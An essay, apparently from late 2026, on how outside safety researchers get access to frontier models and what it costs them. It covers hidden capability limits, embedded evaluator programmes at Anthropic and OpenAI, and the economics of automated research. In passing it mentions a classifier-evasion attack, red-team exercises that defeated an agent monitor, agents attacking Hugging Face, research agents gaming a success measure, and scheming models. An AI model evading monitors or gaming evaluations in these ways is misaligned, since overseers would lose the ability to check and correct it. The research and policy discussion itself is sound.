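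Safety research is also hard to separate from the work that Anthropic wanted to limit. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the examples of filtering a model's early training data for safety, training it afterwards to behave well, and studying its internals, which all use much the same code and methods as building a model. Almost none of the safety researchers the post's author consulted could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, so they were very reluctant to use Fable at all.

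A hidden limit can also spoil an experiment. Suppose an agent gets a sound idea to work in 80% of its attempts on the full model and 40% on the weakened one. A researcher who drops an idea if its first two attempts fail would wrongly drop 4% of sound ideas with the full model and 36% with the weakened one, without knowing which rate applied. More money doesn't fix this, because extra attempts might run on the weakened model too.

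### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the launch, and Goldman (2026) collected some of it in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had done the opposite of what was safe, because it let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Lambert called the policy anti-science. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but thought the visible filters were "a little too trigger-happy".

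Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice every time. API customers would get a refusal with a reason, and automatic switching to the older model would follow within days (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which had let the company release Fable quickly with few false positives. The UK's AI Security Institute had recently published an attack that makes small changes to a prompt until Anthropic's classifier stops flagging it, which depends on seeing the flag. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the same argument would apply to hacking requests, which seem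 more dangerous, and Anthropic had made its limits on those requests visible from the start.

The visible limits were more honest, but they also caught more harmless work, as Anthropic warned. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether, but it was still in force when people discussed Nardo's post, probably in July.

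### What the filters blocked

In several replies to Nardo's post, people complained that refusals were blocking safety work. One, a researcher who works on AI control (finding ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to do harm), said that cyber safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" even on Opus 4.8, and that Fable refused a wider range of work.

Control research predictably runs into this problem. Researchers who want to know whether an agent could hide its actions have to ask for scenarios in which an agent does so, and a classifier may not be able to distinguish such a scenario from a real attempt. In the refund example, the auditor agent might write a test in which the chatbot could alter the company's ledger to hide its mistake, and a cyber filter might reasonably flag that test.

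Other complaints were harder to explain. A researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI might change society, used Fable for about five days to review documents and think through arguments. The filters stopped this work "reasonably often". One blocked question was about a Forethought article's claim that the human brain is undertrained. The researcher first suspected that Fable flagged anything about AI improving itself, then wondered whether the biology filter was responsible.

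A commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had a milder experience. Fable handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful maths in a published machine-learning paper. Opus did the work so well that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being notified. For tasks like that, the filter makes very little difference to the user.

These are a few anecdotes, mostly from the first weeks, when Anthropic admitted that its filters were too sensitive. Lambert quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus. However, that is an average over all customers, so it is weak evidence about safety researchers or agents that run for many hours.

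Suppose a filter flags 1% of an agent's steps, Opus answers those steps instead of Fable, and the agent takes forty steps an hour. The chance that Opus answers at least one step is one in three in an hour of work and 98% in a ten-hour run. This hardly matters if the agent is only doing routine tasks, but if the aim is to measure what Fable can do, the result partly measures Opus.

A tester could throw away every run that included a switch. Even if the tester stopped each run at the first flag, one clean ten-hour run would take about 137 agent-hours on average. At $10 an hour, that is roughly $1,400 instead of $100. A rich group could pay the fourteenfold increase in this example, but if the filter flags the central step of a task every time, no amount of money will produce a clean run.

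### Switching the filters off

Some outsiders can get the filters loosened. A commenter on Nardo's post named two application schemes for cybersecurity work, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but knew of no equivalent for AI research. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act may help evaluators, since it calls for them to test versions with minimal safeguards. It would probably not help a university team that only wants to use Fable as a research assistant, because the team isn't evaluating the model.

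Access varied even among evaluators. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these restrictions for pre-release tests. According to a reply under Nardo's post, Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the strict filters on AI research. A METR employee wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D", but couldn't say whether that was the case.

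Commenters disagreed about that silence. Some thought that a group with special access had good reasons to keep quiet, because the news would attract hackers and prompt other groups to ask for the same access, which might make developers less willing to grant it. The hacking risk is real, as METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026, though the key was only for public models. Others thought it plainly bad if evaluators had agreed not to complain in public about limits on a model that was already on sale, and pointed out that developers can refuse or ignore extra requests with very little effort.

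The second group has the better argument about the limits on AI research. Keeping quiet about access to a secret model protects something, but it is much harder to see whom an evaluator protects by refusing to say whether it can test a public model properly. Readers of its reports need to know that.

Helpful-only models remain the hardest to get. Developers once shared base models freely, partly because they make awkward assistants and few people wanted them. Helpful-only models are far more useful to both safety testers and criminals, and Nardo and a commenter agreed that developers don't share them liberally. An outside group can make its own from an open-weight model, as FAR.AI did with Llama, but it can't buy a helpful-only version of Claude or GPT.

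### Six people inside Anthropic

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic began doing so in October. Reuters reported on October 15 that Anthropic had given six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

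Anthropic planned three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started here. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
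3. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and something close to an employee's access. METR was the only one.

These rights resulted from hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks.

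The first test of the rules came three weeks later, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and outside researchers can't see enough of it to dispute METR's interpretation.

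The terms of that assessment also seem to have let Anthropic redact more than the terms it announced. According to UA.News, the announced terms limit redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. In METR's assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, including whatever might speed up its rivals. Anthropic and METR may have agreed on their terms before the October announcement, or the announced categories may be broader than they sound. Either way, evaluators in the top tier can learn much that they can't share with other outside groups.

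METR didn't buy this access. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, enough to run more than 2,000 agents continuously for a year at $4 an hour each, though it plans to spend the money on many other things. Few outside groups have that much money, and even METR depended on Anthropic's willingness to hand over six laptops. If Anthropic has about 5,000 employees, the six people using them equal 0.12% of its staff, far below the 5% that Nardo considered as a limit.

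### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan and give outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, as ITPro reported, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. OpenAI said that, depending on what each assessment needed, assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

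The terms of the agreements vary a lot. The table combines Mowshowitz's quotes from them with details from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
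| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No length announced | After redactions |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | Nothing about models that exist only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | No length announced | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assessment will examine four claims: that training didn't reward OpenAI's models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first stage covers training and gives Apollo access to selected unreleased models, training data, and records of what OpenAI changed during training and why. Outsiders could hardly study the first claim without this access, because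 paying list prices gets them replies from the finished model, and the claim is about how OpenAI made it.

METR's work is narrow in a different way. It covers one very large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can sample checkpoints from that run, read the records and decide for itself what to look for. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October, when it called for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to investigate internal incidents. METR and OpenAI must still agree on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, before it can go ahead.

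Critics say the programme breaks Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. She thought interviews were essential because employees can tell an outsider what to look for. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams and chooses which staff they meet.

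Apollo's rules for conversations with OpenAI staff are particularly restrictive. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish something it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. Employees who suspect that the company is hiding a problem are probably the ones an evaluator most needs to meet, and they would know that management will hear about the conversation.

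Some of the harshest critics have a grievance against OpenAI. The company fired three safety researchers in the autumn, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and all three condemned the programme. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated OpenAI's agents after the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The parent organisation of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI. But the objections rest mainly on terms that OpenAI and its assessors published, so the objections hold up even if the critics are biased.

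OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. This reply is fair but limited. OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders see checkpoints from its largest training run, and Anthropic's SecureBio agreement is at least as narrow as most of OpenAI's. Mowshowitz called the four assessors good choices and was glad of the access, but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

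### Using the models or studying them

The 2026 agreements mostly let outsiders study the internal models, not use them for their own research as Nardo wanted. OpenAI gives Apollo and Transluce the "tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", and lets METR run experiments on checkpoints from the chosen training run. An Apollo researcher could probably have an internal model read thousands of transcripts for the assessment, but the terms don't give Apollo the right to use it on other projects.

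METR's position at Anthropic is less clear. If its six employees there have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, they can presumably use those teams' internal tools, including Claude. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, and six people with company laptops can't give the rest of METR's staff the same speed-up.

METR's *Featured Research* page describes the closest thing to the access Nardo had in mind. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have provided access and tokens for METR's "evaluations, research, and engineering". Models can speed up research and engineering, so developers do pay for at least some of METR's ordinary use. The page doesn't specify which models, and donated tokens for a public model would remove the cost but not the lag.

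The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why evaluators need good models to help with their work, even when that work is studying other models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days in all at OpenAI. If all three worked eight hours each day, they put in 144 hours, less than a month's work for one person. There was far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and that the team lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing together.

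A better model might have missed less, but nobody has shown that it would have missed little enough to be trusted. As developers' agents produce more of the work, outsiders need agents of similar quality to check it, but the newest ones may be available only to the company being checked.

Short visits to AI developers can still be productive. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise by a METR employee at Anthropic in March also succeeded. An outside group could spend $1 million on public tokens without finding those weaknesses, because the monitoring systems aren't for sale.

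### Who remained outside

The evaluators that gained access were mostly established organisations that the companies already knew. Reuters reports that some experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. Its other partnerships were at an early stage and gave less access and weaker publication rights than METR's.

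Choosing this way is understandable when a leak could help a rival or a criminal, but it also favours groups that get on well with developers. The METR employee in Nardo's discussion wrote that METR is generally "not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level" and leaves many of its options unused as long as it keeps editorial control. That may well be the best way to learn things from a company, but a more confrontational group would have a harder time getting a laptop.

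A professor who is neither a critic nor an evaluator may want to run agents on a question about deception that no company has asked. None of the four OpenAI agreements covers this work, and neither does Anthropic's scheme as announced. Free academic plans and research credits lower the cost, but they don't remove the filters or give earlier access to the next model. The same is true for independent researchers, who in 2023 could sometimes get special access by knowing whom to message.

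Nardo hoped that developers would check who their customers are and relax the filters for those they trust. The cyber schemes show that this can work for vetted outsiders, at least in one field. Extending them to AI research would be harder, because Anthropic would have to decide whether a university lab that trains models is doing safety research or helping a competitor, and many labs do both. PauseAI UK, the campaign group that Nardo used as a test of general release, can presumably pay for Fable 5.2 like any other customer, but it would have to study Anthropic's models with the filters on.

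## Whether the cost of running models is what limits safety research

A group with unfiltered access to the right model still needs more than tokens. It needs people to read what the agents produce, separate chips for experiments, and someone to decide what would count as a good result. Cheaper inference lowers only the token bill, so how much it helps depends on the share of a project's cost that goes to tokens.

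### What the discount is worth

Suppose inference makes up a share s of what a project costs an outside group, and the markup is m. A developer doing the same project pays 1/m as much for inference and the same for everything else. The markup therefore costs the outside group this fraction of its budget:

s(1 − 1/m)

A project that used 1,000 agent-hours at $4 each and 100 hours of human review at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, would cost $19,000. Inference would account for $4,000 of that, so s is 21%. At Anthropic's average markup of 6.8, a developer would pay about 85% less for inference, saving $3,400, or 18% of the total. Even free inference would save only 21%.

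The result changes a lot with the amount of review. Every row below uses 1,000 agent-hours. The last column shows how many projects a developer could do for each one an outside group does on the same budget.

| Human review | Total cost | Inference share | Saved by the discount | Developer's projects per outside project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $4,450 | 90% | 76% | 4.2 |
| 30 hours | $8,500 | 47% | 40% | 1.7 |
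| 100 hours | $19,000 | 21% | 18% | 1.2 |
| 500 hours | $79,000 | 5% | 4% | 1.04 |

The discount halves the cost of this project only if people spend less than about 19 hours on review, or little more than a minute for each hour that an agent works. If they spend 100 hours, a developer that pays its reviewers $184 an hour spends as much on the project as an outside group that pays $150, despite the discount.

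### Chips for experiments

Agents that do AI research also need chips to train and test models. Some people who forecast AI progress expect developers to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference once agents do much of the work, because they think a good researcher can use almost any number of chips. Keeping 2,000 chips busy all year at $2 an hour each costs about $35 million, and the agents helping that researcher will rarely use that much worth of tokens.

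Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects measured costs for some benchmarks in which agents do research or engineering. The table splits the cost of one full pass into tokens and chips, at the prices the post uses.

| Benchmark | Task | Tokens | Chips | Tokens' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 published papers | $9,300 | $360 | 96% |
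| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 data-science competitions | $2,800 | $2,700 | 51% |
| ResearchGym | Attempt five research tasks, three times each | Up to $150 | $540 | Up to 22% |

The token costs for PaperBench and MLE-Bench come from OpenAI's 2024 models, which were expensive. At today's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the same number of tokens on MLE-Bench would cost about $810 without caching, and tokens would fall from 51% to 23% of the total cost.

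Anthropic's own studies also vary in how their costs split between inference and chips. A full 48-hour run in the August study used $960 of inference, and its 75 processor-hours of training would cost about $225 at $3 an hour. Wen and colleagues give only a combined figure of $18,000 for the nine-agent experiment. If those agents also used about $4 of inference an hour, tokens cost $3,200 and chips cost $14,800, nearly five times as much. This split is a guess, since the two studies used different models.

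An outside group rents its chips from companies that compete on price, so it probably pays a much smaller markup on them than on tokens. The bigger problem is that some experiments need more chips than any grant can buy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. If ordinary pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) produced schemers, models that pretend to be aligned while seeking power, researchers might have to try many other forms of pre-training, and the cost would climb very quickly. Developers could run some of those experiments, but outside groups could run almost none, even with free tokens.

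### When tokens are most of the bill

Testing existing models, by contrast, consists almost entirely of running them. One pass through nine benchmarks with nine models cost the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, about $40,000. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so careful testers repeat each test. Running each test eight times would cost about $320,000. Hugging Face says that academics, government AI safety institutes and journalists who want to evaluate the best agents now run out of money before they run into technical problems.

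A developer's discount would make a large difference here. At 85% off, all eight repeats would cost $48,000, not much more than a single pass costs now. The automated chatbot audits described at the start have a similar cost structure if people read only the worst transcripts.

Evaluators can recover some of this money without a discount. In one test of web browsing, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another built on GPT-5 cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. This ninefold difference in cost is larger than Anthropic's markup. Evaluators can also save money by sharing results, because many groups now pay to run the same models on the same tests and publish only a final score. If seven groups shared one full set of results, each would pay about as much as a developer running the tests alone.

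Researchers can shrink a simple question-and-answer benchmark a hundredfold and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink, and the best known method saves only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

### Knowing whether the work is any good

Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. For their own coding task, they included equal numbers of right and wrong answers at every difficulty level, and collected answers from several models so that writing style would reveal less about which were right. But the agents sorted the answers by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were usually right.

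A good test takes expert time to build but can be reused. Suppose, with invented figures, that building one takes 300 hours at $150 an hour, or $45,000. That is $9,000 per project over 5 projects, more than double the $4,000 token bill in the example above, but $450 per project over 100. A developer with many projects therefore benefits more from each test it builds, unless it publishes the test, as Anthropic did with this one.

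Checking can also be quick. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent finding them. They expect checking to get harder if agents are trained only to raise scores, because the ideas may become too strange for people to follow.

Some research has no score. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, researchers try to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In ordinary science, people judge whether an experiment was well designed and what the results mean, and further experiments or mathematics can settle many of their disputes. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and never get to see the answer. He includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and some alignment work, such as describing how an AI might become dangerous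 or arguing that a system is safe to release.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science but a weak one of judging conceptual work. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. They at least have evidence that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but similar evidence about an AI is harder to get.

For conceptual work, the price of tokens hardly matters. If an agent writes a long argument for $4 and an expert spends eight hours deciding whether it is sound, the review costs $1,200, while a developer's discount on tokens saves $3.40. Any advantage the developer has comes from employing more or better experts.

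But Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the rest of alignment research, and expects it to help with the conceptual part. Agents could run many experiments on ways of checking AI work, including methods nobody has thought of yet. He is also cautiously hopeful that people can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If he is right, the work that is hardest to check may not delay the first stage of automation.

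### Two papers that agents tried to write

The most direct evidence on open-ended research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent could not see the papers or find their results online. It had six days, $3,000 in API credits, additional credits for renting chips, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

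In one paper, a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute studied whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. This matters for safety because a model's persona can affect how readily it cheats during training. The other paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data differ so much from the old that the model's accuracy drops.

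Both agents failed, with papers that scored 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6. The first paper's reviewer found its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, needing human help only with one fault in the software that ran them. Most of the study's co-authors had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to what the human teams had tried first. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents reported their negative results honestly.

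The agents had much more trouble deciding what to do next. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested its six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and spent most of the remaining time defending a negative result. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the humans later found, and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own reviews. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

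Money did not limit these two runs. One agent used just over a third of its API budget and the other about 40%. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent all $3,000 in a little over two days and had made little progress testing its best idea at scale. If OpenAI's markup is like Anthropic's, $3,000 would have lasted about two weeks at a developer's cost. The team doubts that more time or money would have changed the outcome, because the reviewers mainly objected to poor choices of data and experiments. Trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off were clearly worse, so some extra spending on tokens did help.

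This is a small study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose. The researchers couldn't test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research, and developers have released stronger models since. The results are good evidence about mid-2026 agents but weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in a year.

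AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary of the study, says that its members spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. At $150 an hour, that review comes to more than $15,000. The two main runs and the GPT-5.6 run used about $5,250 of API credits in total, so tokens were about a quarter of the combined cost, close to the 21% in the example above. These figures leave out chips, the trial runs and the days that expert grading took. A team that wanted only an answer, and not an explanation of how agents fail, could have read much less of the logs.

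### If agents take over the checking

Human review is also expensive for developers. At the example's rate of one hour of review for every ten agent-hours, the 30,000 agents Anthropic was running in August would need about 12,600 people reviewing 40 hours a week, roughly two and a half times its workforce. Most of those agents were probably not doing work that needs so much review, but a developer can't use that many agents for open-ended research unless software does most of the checking.

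If experts are the limit, the gap between developers and outside groups depends on how many experts each has. A developer with 100 reviewers would have a 20-fold advantage over an outside group with 5, even if the developer had 120 times as many agent-hours.

Automated checking would change this. It would make research cheaper for everyone, but it would also make the markup matter more and so widen the gap. If agents spent another 1,000 hours checking the work in the original example, and people then needed only 10 hours, the outside group's cost would halve, from $19,000 to $9,500. The developer's would fall from $15,600 to $2,700. With equal budgets, the developer could then do 3.5 projects for each one the outside group did, up from 1.2.

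Nobody knows yet how well agents can evaluate research. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study rejected two bad papers, but the study included no good ones, so it can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised one. Carlsmith expects strong commercial pressure to solve the problem, since companies need to evaluate AI work in many fields. A solution would probably help outside groups too, once the methods were on sale or published.

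### What money doesn't buy

Developers also have advantages that don't appear in a project's budget. Only Anthropic could test a method from the nine-agent experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, where the method made no clear difference. Wen and colleagues add that a method has to use hardware efficiently and fit a company's existing systems, which outsiders can't easily test. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback, and agents may need both to learn to do alignment research well. Developers employ many of those experts and have records of how their own staff work.

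Outside groups have more freedom to choose their questions and less reason to want a particular answer. A developer has little to gain from publishing a careful test in which its model's research gets a strong reject. OpenAI gave Kirgis and colleagues the credits for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, but they chose the question and drew their own conclusions. Outsiders are also well suited to comparing models from several companies because they don't have to worry about making a rival look good. Such work can use many tokens, so price still matters in one of the areas where independence is most useful.

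### How much computing developers give to safety

A developer's low costs help safety research only as far as the developer lets its safety teams use its chips. The best available figure on that access is still Anthropic's 6% of AI research computing, which covers only July 13 to 20.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Reuters described it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carried out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* fits that account, reporting that between 6% and 12% of computing went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12% as the share of research computing that AI-driven work used for any purpose. Reuters' reading is more likely because two accounts support it. If EconoTimes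 is right, the earlier guess that about 3,600 of Anthropic's agents worked on safety uses the wrong percentage, and applying the 6% to the whole fleet would give 1,800.

Even 6% is a lot of money. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates from third-quarter figures that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, up from $433 million in 2023. Research, training and internal use took about two-thirds of its computing in the first half of 2026. If that share and the 6% both still hold, safety work gets about $1.6 billion of computing a year, while METR's commitments of about $71 million also have to pay for its staff.

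Whether a larger share of computing would help safety research depends on what limits that research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that computing spent on safety builds knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe. In its main case, moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results come from a model with assumed numbers, and the benefit would be smaller if safety teams ran short of good tests or expert reviewers before they ran short of chips.

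Outsiders can't yet check the 6% figure themselves. Anthropic says that the evaluators it embeds will monitor key measurements such as this one. Dean and Larsen propose that every developer log its computing by task and publish the totals. They think strong audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all computing, the audits could detect a large move away from capability research but would be of little use for checking safety's share, which is no bigger than the error.
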